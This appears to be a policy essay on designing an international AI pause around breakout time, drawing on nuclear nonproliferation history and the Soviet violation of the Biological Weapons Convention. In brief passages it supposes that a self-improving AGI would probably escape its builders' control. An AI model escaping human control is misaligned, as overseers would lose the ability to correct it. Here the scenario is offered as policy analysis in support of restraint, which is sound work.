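A proposal from September 2026 would apply the idea behind the Iran deal to a pause in AI development. Most proposals forbid training runs above a certain size or models above a certain ability. This one would set limits strict enough that a skilled and well-funded team, starting from what the agreement allows, would need at least two to three years to build dangerous AI. It defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human help or that can help people carry out attacks with biological weapons.

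The margin is that long because nobody can measure an AI breakout time the way engineers measure uranium enrichment. Having half the uranium for a bomb does not help anyone make the rest, but a model that is close to dangerous speeds up research on its successor, so the last stage may be the fastest. The proposal aims for three years to be confident of at least one, since a margin planned as one year could turn out to be four months.

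Under the proposal, an agreement that allowed a stronger model could compensate by allowing fewer chips, and the authority in charge would adjust both limits in response to events. If somebody leaked a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, the authority could order the destruction of the strongest permitted model and fall back to the one before it. If somebody published the weights of a model above the limit, nobody could recall them, so the authority would reduce the number of chips anyone could own.

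Meeting the target may already require reversing some AI progress. The author thought self-improving AI was only one to two years away at the current pace, less than the margin the proposal demands. The author's instinct was therefore to destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, which were among the strongest models of the time. This would also stop competitors from distilling those models. But it could set anyone back by at most six to eight months, because the best models with public weights were only that far behind.

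Destroying model weights would be harder to verify than shipping uranium abroad. Inspectors can measure uranium, yet they cannot now account for Iran's. A large model's weights can be stored on drives that fit in a suitcase, and an inspector who watches a company erase its copies cannot know whether an intelligence agency has another. A party with a hidden copy would have a shorter breakout time than everyone else believed.

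The limits on chips also have to cover whole countries. The proposal's limit is on how many chips one owner may hold, which would restrain a company or a secret project, but a government that left openly could seize every chip on its territory. In the earlier invented example, training a dangerous AI takes 1,000,000 H100-equivalents three months. A country with five million could finish in about 18 days if it could use them all together. For the training to take three years, the whole country could have only about 83,000.

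Even that number of chips would have to fall as algorithms improved. If they improved 1.5-fold a year, a training run that would take three years at the start of the agreement would take only one year if it began 2.7 years later. To keep the figure at three years, the authority would have to remove a third of the remaining chips every year. If algorithms improved 1.1-fold a year, the fall from three years to one would take about 11 years. These figures understate the breakout time, perhaps by a lot, because they leave out the time a country would spend on research and failed attempts. They still suggest that a large country could keep a breakout time of years only by giving up most of its AI chips or letting foreign governments control access to them.

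This approach conflicts with a popular view about when to pause. *Pause For Thought*, a review of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, describes a "surgical" pause that begins just before AI becomes dangerous. The reason for waiting is that alignment researchers learn more from advanced models. But a pause at that moment would have almost the shortest breakout time possible, because anybody who left the agreement would start from the same models as the safety researchers.

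### When a pause ends

Chips and ideas that accumulate during a pause, known as an overhang, shorten the breakout time while the agreement lasts and could make progress very fast once it ends. *Pause For Thought* illustrates the worry with a six-month pause. Chips would keep improving, and when the pause ended, companies would rush to train models that used all of the improvement at once. Researchers would then face one large jump, when they might otherwise have had several small steps with time to find and fix problems at each.

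Under the assumptions used here, the jump after a ten-year pause would suddenly erase roughly a quarter of the delay. Suppose that during the pause computing power per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year and algorithms improve 1.1-fold a year. A developer with the same budget could then do the equivalent of 36 times as much training. If computing power would double every six months without a pause, as in Gan's model, growth of that size would take about two and a half years.

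AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technical progress for such jumps and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once somebody put a jet engine in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, though it did not quite return to the old trend.

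The same essay suggests why overhangs are rare. Governments usually extend temporary bans or replace them with rules stricter than those before the ban, as happened after American scientists halted some genetic engineering experiments in 1974. Investors and students also lose interest in a technology that might stay illegal. And since AI companies buy so many of the world's advanced chips, a ban on their largest projects would give chipmakers less reason to improve those chips. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that a pause would reduce spending on research, chip factories and supporting infrastructure, so a developer who resumed work would face several shortages at once.

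A reader of AI Impacts replied that AI might be an exception. Most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, which a ban stops. But if computing power limits AI, computing power will keep getting cheaper during a pause, because people also want chips for other purposes. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses whether a paused laboratory would resume at its old rate or catch up to where it would have been without the pause, and describes an outcome in between as likely. An agreement that also restricted chip production would leave the laboratory less to catch up on.

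Another reader suggested a closer precedent, the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. The major powers limited their battleships until the system collapsed in 1936, while aircraft kept improving. By the reader's count, the United States then increased its aircraft carrier strength about eightfold in four years of war. The essay's author looked into this and was unconvinced, because the figures for total tonnage were unreliable and showed a surge mainly in the American navy, and because a naval historian argued that the war explained the growth in carriers more than the treaties did.

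That is a good reason to doubt that the treaties caused the surge, but it gives little reassurance about AI. Most of the arguments against overhang concern a government that slowly relaxes its own rules in peacetime. A restraint agreement could also end because one great power leaves during a confrontation with another, and then both would have a reason to spend as much as they could. Nora Belrose, a critic of pausing who took part in the 2023 debate, expected similar pressure even without a war. She argued that as countries outside the pause caught up, those inside would want to lift it quickly, and lifting it gradually would become hard.

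## States that could build nuclear weapons and did not

How long an agreement not to build a technology lasts depends on how often governments that could build it decide to do so. Nobody knows how often that would happen with AGI. The evidence on nuclear weapons covers eighty years, and most of the states that could have built them never did.

A state has nuclear latency if it could build nuclear weapons but hasn't. The hardest part of building one is making the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Researchers therefore identify latency by looking for plants that enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Both kinds of plant also serve nuclear power stations, so a state can become able to make a bomb without wanting one.

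Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) used "hedging" for states that deliberately keep a real option to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly, without building them or giving up the option. The Netherlands has the industrial ability but doesn't hedge, because it enriches uranium commercially and has shown no serious interest in a bomb. A state that renounces nuclear weapons gives up the option, usually by signing a treaty and letting inspectors into its plants, though its centrifuges may look the same as those of the Netherlands or a hedging state.

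The political scientist Vipin Narang sorts hedgers by what holds them back, according to *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022), a review of his book *Seeking the Bomb*. A technical hedger has no urgent enemy and develops useful technology just in case. An insurance hedger has a dangerous enemy but also a great power that has promised to defend it, and it prepares to build if that promise fails. A hard hedger has a dangerous enemy and no such ally, but it holds back because its own politicians can't agree to build. The restraint could end if a technical hedger gained an enemy, an insurance hedger came to doubt its ally, or a hard hedger's government changed. None of these would require the state to learn anything new about making bombs.

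### How many states held back

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, but only 10 of them built any. They started with the 69 countries that had ever run a research reactor and searched trade journals and other records for enrichment or reprocessing plants, accepting a plant only if two independent sources confirmed it. They found 241 plants.

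This definition of capacity is generous, since a single laboratory or an unfinished plant was enough to put a country on the list. Fuhrmann later raised the total to 33. According to Lodgaard's review of that work, thirteen of these countries could make only gram quantities of fissile material, ten could make enough for at least one bomb but stayed unarmed, and ten built weapons. So half of the twenty countries that could produce a bomb's worth of material built the bomb, a much less comforting proportion than ten out of 31.

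On the other hand, many of these countries built the plants because they were interested in weapons. Twenty-two of the original 31 had a military purpose for at least one plant. If the ability had been a by-product of ordinary industry, a smaller share of the countries that had it would probably have built weapons. AI is closer to that situation, because companies buy chips for commercial reasons and many governments will become able to build AGI without having sought that ability.

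Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts countries by intention instead, and finds that 31 at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 launched one and 10 acquired deliverable weapons. The match with Fuhrmann and Tkach's total of 31 is a coincidence, since they count plants and Bleek counts interest in weapons. The figure of 17 is uncertain, and another institute's summary of the same paper gives 16. Scholars also disagree about individual countries. Hymans studied Argentina in detail and concluded that it never had a nuclear weapons project, although an earlier dataset listed it as pursuing weapons from 1978 to 1990.

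New nuclear powers have also become rarer. After India's test in 1974, the CIA predicted that ten more nations had the potential and incentive to follow, but only three did, according to an article on the history site Bunk.

| Period | Countries that acquired nuclear weapons | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945–1974 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India | 7 |
| 1975–2006 | South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea | 3 |
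| 2007–2026 | None | 0 |

Since the early 1970s, about a dozen countries without nuclear weapons have had enrichment or reprocessing plants at any one time. Three such countries built nuclear weapons over about fifty years, which gives a rough estimate of 0.5 percent per country per year. At that rate, a single country has a 78 percent chance of going fifty years without building a bomb, but the chance that all twelve do so is only 5 percent.

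Both figures describe the same record, which suggests that a typical government can restrain itself for decades, but not that every government will. New nuclear powers may also be appearing less often, as they would in the fading case described earlier. It is too soon to be sure, because even at the earlier rate of three every fifty years, there would be a 30 percent chance of seeing none for twenty years.

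### Japan and Sweden

Japan owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of it is in Britain and France, but the 8 or 9 tonnes in Japan would be enough for about a thousand bombs, using the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) figure of 8 kilograms per bomb. In 1999 American military intelligence estimated that Japan could build a crude nuclear device within a year, according to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of a book by Fuhrmann. But Japan has been a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) since 1976, and IAEA inspectors check its nuclear plants.

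Narang attributes Japan's restraint to the American promise to defend it. Shaw reports that whenever Japan's security has worsened, its leaders have hinted in public that they might build nuclear weapons, and the United States has repeated its promise in response. Japan's restraint is therefore partly a bargain in which it gets protection as long as it doesn't build them. The memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki surely matters as well, and since 1967 governments have followed a policy of not possessing nuclear weapons, making them or allowing them into the country. But Japan has never had to go without both nuclear weapons and an ally, so nobody can say how long public feeling alone would have kept it from building them.

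Sweden is a better test of that, since it was neutral and close to the Soviet Union. It began nuclear weapons research soon after the Second World War, and in the 1950s its commanders wanted small bombs to use against an invasion. The governing Social Democrats were split, and the party's women's federation strongly opposed building them. The government put off the decision for years and allowed research into defence against nuclear weapons, which also kept open the option of building them. By the mid-1960s many officers preferred to spend the money on aircraft and other conventional weapons, and in 1968 Sweden signed the NPT.

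Switzer (2024), in *Seeking The Bomb*, another review of Narang's book, says that Sweden and Switzerland were stopped less by technical problems or foreign interference than by ambivalence about whether a bomb would deter an attack or make the region less stable. Sweden's case comes closest to restraint by persuasion. The government kept postponing a decision for more than a decade, which gave opponents time to make their argument, and they won the domestic debate. Even Sweden isn't a pure example, because some historians think its leaders privately counted on American help in a war.

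### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan had American protection but tried to build weapons anyway, because they doubted that protection would last. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a secret programme around 1970, when the United States was preparing to withdraw a division of its troops. He tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but South Korea gave up the purchase in 1976 after American officials threatened to block loans and reconsider the whole security relationship.

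Taiwan started a nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 not to reprocess fuel, but it secretly continued the programme. The work ended only in 1988, after Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States. The United States used the information he brought to make Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied its plutonium.

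The pressure worked because both governments depended on the United States for their survival. There is little sign that either changed its mind about the value of a bomb, and both were already parties to the NPT while their scientists were working on one. Switzer cites a practical objection to Narang's scheme that fits these cases well. A signed defence pact restrains the weaker state only if that state believes its protector would fight.

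Narang found that ten states tried to develop nuclear weapons in secret and that only South Africa succeeded. This is encouraging for efforts to stop covert projects, although ten cases are few and the nine failures had various causes. Inspectors played a modest part in those failures. In Taiwan, the most important factors were an informant inside the programme and an ally able to act on his reports.

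### Brazil and Argentina

Neither Brazil nor Argentina expected the other to invade, but each had a nuclear programme that was not under full international inspection. Narang classifies both as technical hedgers. According to a secret 1978 Brazilian document that Fuhrmann quotes, the ability to build weapons was valuable because it increased the country's political and economic bargaining power.

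Argentina and Brazil came to trust each other in stages. In the 1980s civilian governments replaced military ones, and the new presidents invited each other to visit enrichment plants that their predecessors had built in secret. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to examine the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects the plants in both countries. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

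Mutual inspection probably helped Argentina and Brazil prove that they weren't building a bomb more than it stopped them from building one. If Hymans is right, Argentina had no weapons project for the inspectors to stop. Inspection also left both countries' abilities largely in place, and Brazil still enriches uranium. The same method could help with AI wherever rivals already want to hold back and each mainly fears that the other is cheating.

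### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa secretly built six bombs and is the only country to have dismantled nuclear weapons it made itself. President F. W. de Klerk decided in 1989 to dismantle them, and workers finished in 1991. South Africa joined the NPT that year and publicly disclosed the bombs in 1993.

By the time South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, its reasons for wanting them had faded. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. The white government was also preparing to give up its monopoly on power, and some observers suspect that it didn't want its successors to inherit the bombs. South Africa kept much of the highly enriched uranium, under inspection, so even after disarming it had part of what it needed to build new weapons.

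North Korea, by contrast, built nuclear weapons. It had joined the NPT in 1985 and agreed with the United States in 1994 to freeze the reactor that could make its plutonium. Shaw writes that the freeze worked as a verified obstacle while it lasted. But North Korea also pursued enriched uranium, the United States was slow to deliver what it had promised, and the agreement collapsed.

The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it one day before it took effect. When it withdrew in January 2003, it claimed it needed only one more day. Before the country's first nuclear test, in 2006, officials showed some visiting Americans a jar of plutonium and told them they had now seen North Korea's deterrent.

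China could have stopped North Korea, which depended on it, from building nuclear weapons. According to Switzer, Narang thinks that China preferred a nuclear-armed neighbour that kept American and South Korean forces at a distance. The United States had made similar choices about Israel, and about Pakistan while it needed help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. In all three cases, a great power could have enforced non-proliferation but gave priority to another interest.

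### Whether staying on the threshold pays

An agreement would be easier to keep if states gained something from having the ability to build but not using it. Governments have tried to benefit from being able to build nuclear weapons without building them. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked, and added that whether this happened depended mostly on other countries.

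*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three threats that a state without nuclear weapons can make. It can threaten to build them, which its neighbours would dislike even if it never used them. It can threaten to build them during a war and then strike back. Or it can come so close to having a bomb that an attacker isn't sure whether it already has one.

Researchers disagree about whether nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb without having one, deters adversaries. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that a state with enrichment or reprocessing plants was nearly 40 percent less likely to become the target of a military dispute, but called the evidence preliminary. Mehta and Whitlark tested several military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Robison and colleagues found that the risk of attack rises as a state gets closer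 to a bomb and drops sharply once it has one.

Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, offers a way to reconcile these results, arguing that the effect depends on whether the state seems to be racing for a bomb. He compared how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations before and after one of them acquired the plants. Over the next six years, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 percent more similar if the new owner showed restraint, and 10 to 32 percent less similar if it was racing for a bomb. He also found that states that raced ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

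The statistics can't fully separate cause from effect, because states on improving terms with their rivals have less reason to race. But the finding is plausible, and it agrees with *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017). *Atomic Leverage* argues that moderate latency wins the most concessions from the United States, because a state with too little can't make a believable threat to build weapons and one with too much can't make a believable promise to stop.

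If the same holds for AI, governments that sign a restraint agreement will have reason both to comply visibly and to keep plenty of chips and engineers. This reserve would make members more comfortable with the agreement but leave their breakout times short. Doubt about how close a state is to AGI would also deter rivals less than doubt about nuclear weapons does, because a rival that suspects the state has nearly finished has reason to strike first.

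### What persuasion could supply

Several causes of restraint usually acted together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Levite (2019) warns that such research depends on good primary documents, which governments tend to keep secret. Shaw adds that Narang studied only states that had considered a bomb, so his theory can't explain why most countries never considered one. Despite these limits, the cases allow a rough judgement about what persuasion can do.

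Japan and South Korea chose not to build nuclear weapons partly because they were protected by an ally that had them. If every country is persuaded to renounce AGI, none will have one with which to protect its allies. A state that feared a rival's secret project would have to rely on allies with conventional forces or nuclear weapons, which might deter an open attack but would be less help against an AGI that was already running.

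Warnings alone would not have stopped South Korea or Taiwan, whose governments gave in to threats from a country they depended on. Persuasion could still help by first convincing the stronger country that enforcement is worthwhile. The three cases in which China or the United States chose not to enforce show why this is necessary. It would not help when the country that wants to build is itself one of the strongest, because no other country has the same leverage over it.

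High costs also restrained some states, and a good argument does not change those costs. Inspections, by contrast, require a government's consent, which persuasion may well secure. Once in place, they continue to restrain a successor who was never persuaded, as long as that successor lets the inspectors stay.

Persuasion has its best record in domestic politics. Shaw writes that the two main policies that follow from Narang's work are splitting the domestic consensus for a bomb and delaying a programme until politics changes. Sweden shows that an open debate can split the consensus. But Switzer points out that Narang has no general theory of how such a consensus forms or breaks, so nobody can reliably reproduce Sweden's outcome. Splitting a consensus may also be harder where citizens can't discuss secret weapons programmes at all.

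International norms are the remaining possible explanation for this restraint. Levite attributes the small number of nuclear powers mainly to a political climate, created by the United States, that encouraged states to give up their nuclear ambitions. Persuasion was part of this, but the United States also offered alliances and reactor fuel and made threats, so the norm does not deserve all the credit.

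Governments could have a reason to forgo AGI that they lacked with nuclear weapons. Those that renounced nuclear weapons generally believed that a bomb would protect its owner. If governments came to believe that an AGI would probably escape its builder's control, they would see building one as a danger to themselves and would not need an ally's promise of protection to hold back. This reason would weaken if a later government was less convinced of the danger, or if some government thought its own engineers had solved the control problem.

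### The record in 2026

The countries most able to build nuclear weapons have recently talked more openly about doing so. Polls regularly find that around 70 percent of South Koreans want their country to have them. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build its own if the threat from the North grew. Three months later the United States gave South Korea a larger say in planning for nuclear war, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. In late 2025 the United States also said that it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. South Korea behaved like an insurance hedger, a state that keeps the option of building weapons in case its ally fails to protect it. These arrangements eased the immediate pressure but left South Korea more able to build weapons than before.

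An official in the Japanese prime minister's office told reporters in December 2025 that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government replied that its policy had not changed. European leaders have mostly discussed relying on an ally's nuclear weapons. In March 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, offered to open a debate about whether France's weapons could protect its allies, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that Poland should look at its nuclear options. Doubt about American protection explains most of this discussion. Neither Japan nor Poland has started to build nuclear weapons.

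Some states now also have an economic reason to enrich uranium, which would bring them closer to being able to build a weapon. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that Russia has over 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity and that several countries are considering their own plants in case supplies fail. RSIS stresses that the ability to build a bomb does not necessarily lead to one. But as more states gain that ability, more of them have to keep choosing not to use it.

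Meanwhile, the members of the NPT no longer agree on much. The treaty forbids most of its 191 parties from acquiring nuclear weapons, allows five countries to keep theirs for the time being, and obliges those five to pursue disarmament. The parties hold a conference every five years to review it. The May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed statement, which had never happened before, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026).

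Do Hung Viet, the president of the 2026 NPT Review Conference, chose not to put the final draft to the delegates. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants. Earlier conferences had failed in 2022 over Ukraine and in 2015 over a proposed weapons-free zone in the Middle East.

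Six months later Khotcholava (2026), of the UN's disarmament research institute, found the same divisions still in place. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may prove right, but a failed conference doesn't release anyone from the treaty, and inspections continue wherever governments admit the inspectors. The earlier failures did not cause a wave of withdrawals. The damage is more likely to show up later, if members are less willing to help punish the next country that breaks the treaty.

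The complaint about fairness could do the most harm. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators removed much of the draft's stronger language on disarmament, including criticism of states that were enlarging their arsenals. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other countries would keep their side of the treaty if the nuclear powers did not keep theirs.

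### How far the comparison holds

Optimists can fairly point out that almost nobody in the 1960s expected so few nuclear powers. Governments came to tolerate rivals that could have built a bomb, and most continued to do so through wars, coups and changes of leader. If politicians could do this with a weapon they wanted, they might also do it with AGI, which frightens them.

Nuclear restraint was easier partly because bombs are hard to make. A country that wants one today still has to enrich uranium or make plutonium, which takes special plants and usually years of work. Better centrifuges have made enrichment easier, but it is still beyond the reach of a small company, whereas the cost of building AGI could keep falling. The number of latent nuclear states has stayed at roughly a dozen for half a century, and the number of parties able to build AGI would probably not stay level for that long.

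Suppose that only two countries could build AGI when an agreement began, and that each had a 0.5 percent chance per year of breaking it, the rate estimated for a typical latent nuclear state. The agreement would have about a 1 percent chance of failing in the first year. If the number of capable parties then doubled every five years, as in the growing case described earlier, the agreement would have only about a one-in-three chance of lasting twenty years. The nuclear rate may be too high for governments that fear AGI, or too low for countries that no protector can restrain.

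The consequences of failure differ as well. Three new nuclear powers in fifty years counts as a success only because the world could withstand all three. The NPT and North Korea's neighbours survived North Korea's departure from the treaty. Other states could respond with sanctions, missile defences and stronger alliances, and they can still hope to persuade North Korea to disarm, as South Africa did. If a single misaligned AGI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, states would have no comparable chance to respond.

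Enforcement is perhaps the most serious difference. Under the NPT, weaker states give up nuclear weapons that five powers keep, and those powers have an interest in keeping others from joining them. A ban on AGI would have to bind the United States and China first, because they are closest to building it. That would be fairer than the NPT and would answer Nakamitsu's complaint. But a country that already had nuclear weapons did much to stop South Korea and Taiwan from building them, and under an AGI ban no country would be in that position.

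Switzer notes that only major powers can race openly for a bomb without fear of being stopped, and that all of them already have one. The countries that held back were mostly smaller, protected by another country's nuclear weapons, or under pressure from a much stronger country. The United States and the Soviet Union had no protector and no country that could forbid them, and both built the bomb within a few years of deciding to. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence of how Brazil or South Korea might behave under an AI agreement, but much weaker evidence of whether the United States and China would keep to one.

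## Secret Soviet weapons work under the Biological Weapons Convention

The United States and the Soviet Union kept their nuclear weapons but promised to give up biological ones under the Biological Weapons Convention, which was signed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Convention resembles a ban on AGI more closely than the NPT does, because it binds the strongest countries on the same terms as everyone else. The Soviet Union helped write the Convention, then violated it until the country dissolved.

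### What the Convention forbids and allows

Parties to the Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also promise not to make weapons to deliver them, and to destroy any they already have or convert them to peaceful use. Whether an activity is legal therefore depends mostly on its purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe in order to develop a vaccine, and the Convention does not ban research. A visitor to such a laboratory might have to know what its staff intended to do with the microbe to tell whether they were breaking the treaty.

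Britain proposed the treaty in a stricter form. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the British draft banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions. The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons and thought they had little military value, so it had less reason than usual to insist on inspections. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

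President Nixon had announced in November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive programme, whatever other countries did. Scientists including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had urged the White House to do this. They argued that a country with nuclear weapons did not need biological ones, and that developing them would show poorer countries how to get a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the laboratories to other work.

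The United States' decision to give up biological weapons is a rare example of a great power abandoning a kind of weapon largely because its advisers made a good argument. It was also an easy case, since the country kept its nuclear arsenal and lost nothing its generals valued much. The treaty did not cause the decision, which came more than two years earlier.

The American disposal of biological weapons did not persuade the Soviet Union. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) recounts that the Soviet health minister toured some of the former American weapons buildings in August 1972. The minister complained that the visit was superficial, although reporters had watched the disposal of the weapons and workers were turning the buildings into cancer laboratories.

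### A weapons programme with a civilian cover

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before the convention was signed, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who published a history of the programme in 2012, had to reconstruct this decision mainly from interviews because the documents are still secret. The officers who ran the programme have never admitted that it was offensive. The account of how the programme worked is therefore more reliable than the account of why Soviet leaders wanted it.

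The ministries of defence, agriculture and health took part in the weapons programme, along with a new organisation called Biopreparat. Biopreparat looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but answered to a directorate of the military's General Staff. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly lists five military laboratories and nearly 50 institutes under civilian cover. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later put its staff at about 30,000. According to the Federation of American Scientists, only 1,000 to 2,000 of its scientists were experts on deadly pathogens.

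The cover story was convincing because much of it was true. The Soviet Union had a large industry that made medicines and food supplements, and a 1974 decree promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and manufacturing. An earlier, top-secret decree had ordered the creation of Biopreparat for military purposes. Officials classified the biological weapons programme more highly than the nuclear weapons programme, and Zilinskas thinks that only a few people even within the General Staff knew of it while its expansion was being planned.

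The Soviet Union also kept at least seven or eight plants in reserve that could begin mass production within a year of an order. Its breakout time for a large arsenal was therefore about a year, the same as the Iran nuclear deal aimed for, but other governments did not know that the plants had a military purpose.

### Why the Soviet leaders continued

Some of the pressure came from scientists who wanted money. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, saw military research as a way to catch up. Colleagues credited him with saying that the party's leaders would refuse to pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas is unsure whether Ovchinnikov said this, but reports that nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov did more than anyone else to win political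 support for the programme.

The generals also supported the programme because they believed that the United States was ahead in the overall balance of power, and they tried to match any new technology that it might turn into a weapon. Some officers thought biological weapons were useless now that the country had so many nuclear ones, but they lost the argument. The programme's supporters could also expect to keep it secret, because the treaty provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union could therefore have the weapons while other countries believed it had given them up.

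The KGB, the Soviet security service, also told many people in the programme that the Americans were cheating. Every former scientist from the secret laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed was required to attend KGB briefings on a supposed American weapons programme. Some thought the briefings were crude propaganda. Senior intelligence officers probably knew that the American programme had ended, but they did not necessarily tell their subordinates.

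The United States had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about American biological and chemical weapons to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to send messages saying that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

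It is unclear how much harm the messages did. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the messages might have led the Soviet Union to expand its work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the messages had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be right, because the false messages might have enlarged one part of a programme that leaders wanted anyway. Soviet spies also never found an American weapons site, which should have made their superiors doubt that there was one.

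A visit corrected the belief for at least one person. In December 1991 Alibek travelled to the United States with a Soviet delegation that inspected former weapons sites. He later wrote that he saw no sign of an active programme and realised that his superiors had misled him. He moved to the United States the following year and described the Soviet programme to American officials.

### From suspicion to proof

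In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten or handled meat from infected animals. The American government suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city and asked for an explanation in March 1980. In January 1984 it formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Convention.

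Even American scientists disagreed about the accusation. Meselson examined the Soviet explanation in the 1980s and thought it plausible. His judgement was reasonable on the evidence available, since anthrax does spread through bad meat and no outsider could visit the city. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States to defend the explanation.

Meselson changed his mind after he was able to investigate. He and his colleagues visited the city in 1992 and 1993, interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been in the days before falling ill. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from the military laboratory in the direction the wind blew on one day in early April. Farm animals had died further along the same line. Bad meat could not explain this pattern. KGB officers had confiscated hospital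 records, but two local pathologists had hidden notes and samples from their autopsies for more than a decade.

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. According to FAS, the weapons programme he described was ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated. In March 1990 the two governments demanded that the Soviet Union close it. They then raised it with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times before August 1991, without success.

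Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Soviet leaders had been discussing it since 1986, when they considered destroying the stockpiles and keeping everything else. This would have removed the most obvious evidence but left the country able to rearm. Gorbachev also faced food shortages and republics that wanted independence, and his own military officials were lying to him about the programme.

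In the same period, the Soviet Union also breached a treaty on missile defence by building a large radar station near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, but this violation ended very differently. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes the American message that further arms agreements would be impossible until Moscow verifiably corrected the violation. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to take the station down. American satellites could photograph the radar and confirm its removal, so the Soviet Union could not satisfy the Americans with a false statement.

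Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the biological programme in 1992 under American pressure and promised to end it. That September, after more defectors reported that the work was continuing, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a joint statement promising access to the Russian military's biological sites. Negotiators argued over the terms from 1993 until 1996 and then gave up, and the military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders.

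| Event | Year | Years after the Convention took effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Convention takes effect while the Soviet programme is growing | 1975 | 0 |
| Anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk | 1979 | 4 |
| The United States asks for an explanation | 1980 | 5 |
| The United States formally accuses the Soviet Union | 1984 | 9 |
| Pasechnik describes the programme to British officials | 1989 | 14 |
| Yeltsin admits it | 1992 | 17 |
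| Meselson and colleagues publish their study | 1994 | 19 |

Western governments were suspicious for almost a decade before an insider told them what was happening, and the programme kept growing during that time. Inspections might have shortened the delay, but so might better spying or easier emigration for Soviet scientists. Without the accident, the American government would have had much less reason to make its accusation in 1984.

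Historians disagree about why Yeltsin's promise failed. Leitenberg calls him "unconcerned and essentially oblivious" and notes that he never dismissed the officials who had run the programme. Zilinskas thinks Yeltsin tried to close the programme but the defence ministry undermined him. On either account, a president's public promise was not enough to close the military sites. Persuading national leaders may likewise not be enough to end AGI projects, because the officials who run a secret project may be the hardest people to persuade and the best placed to deceive everyone else.

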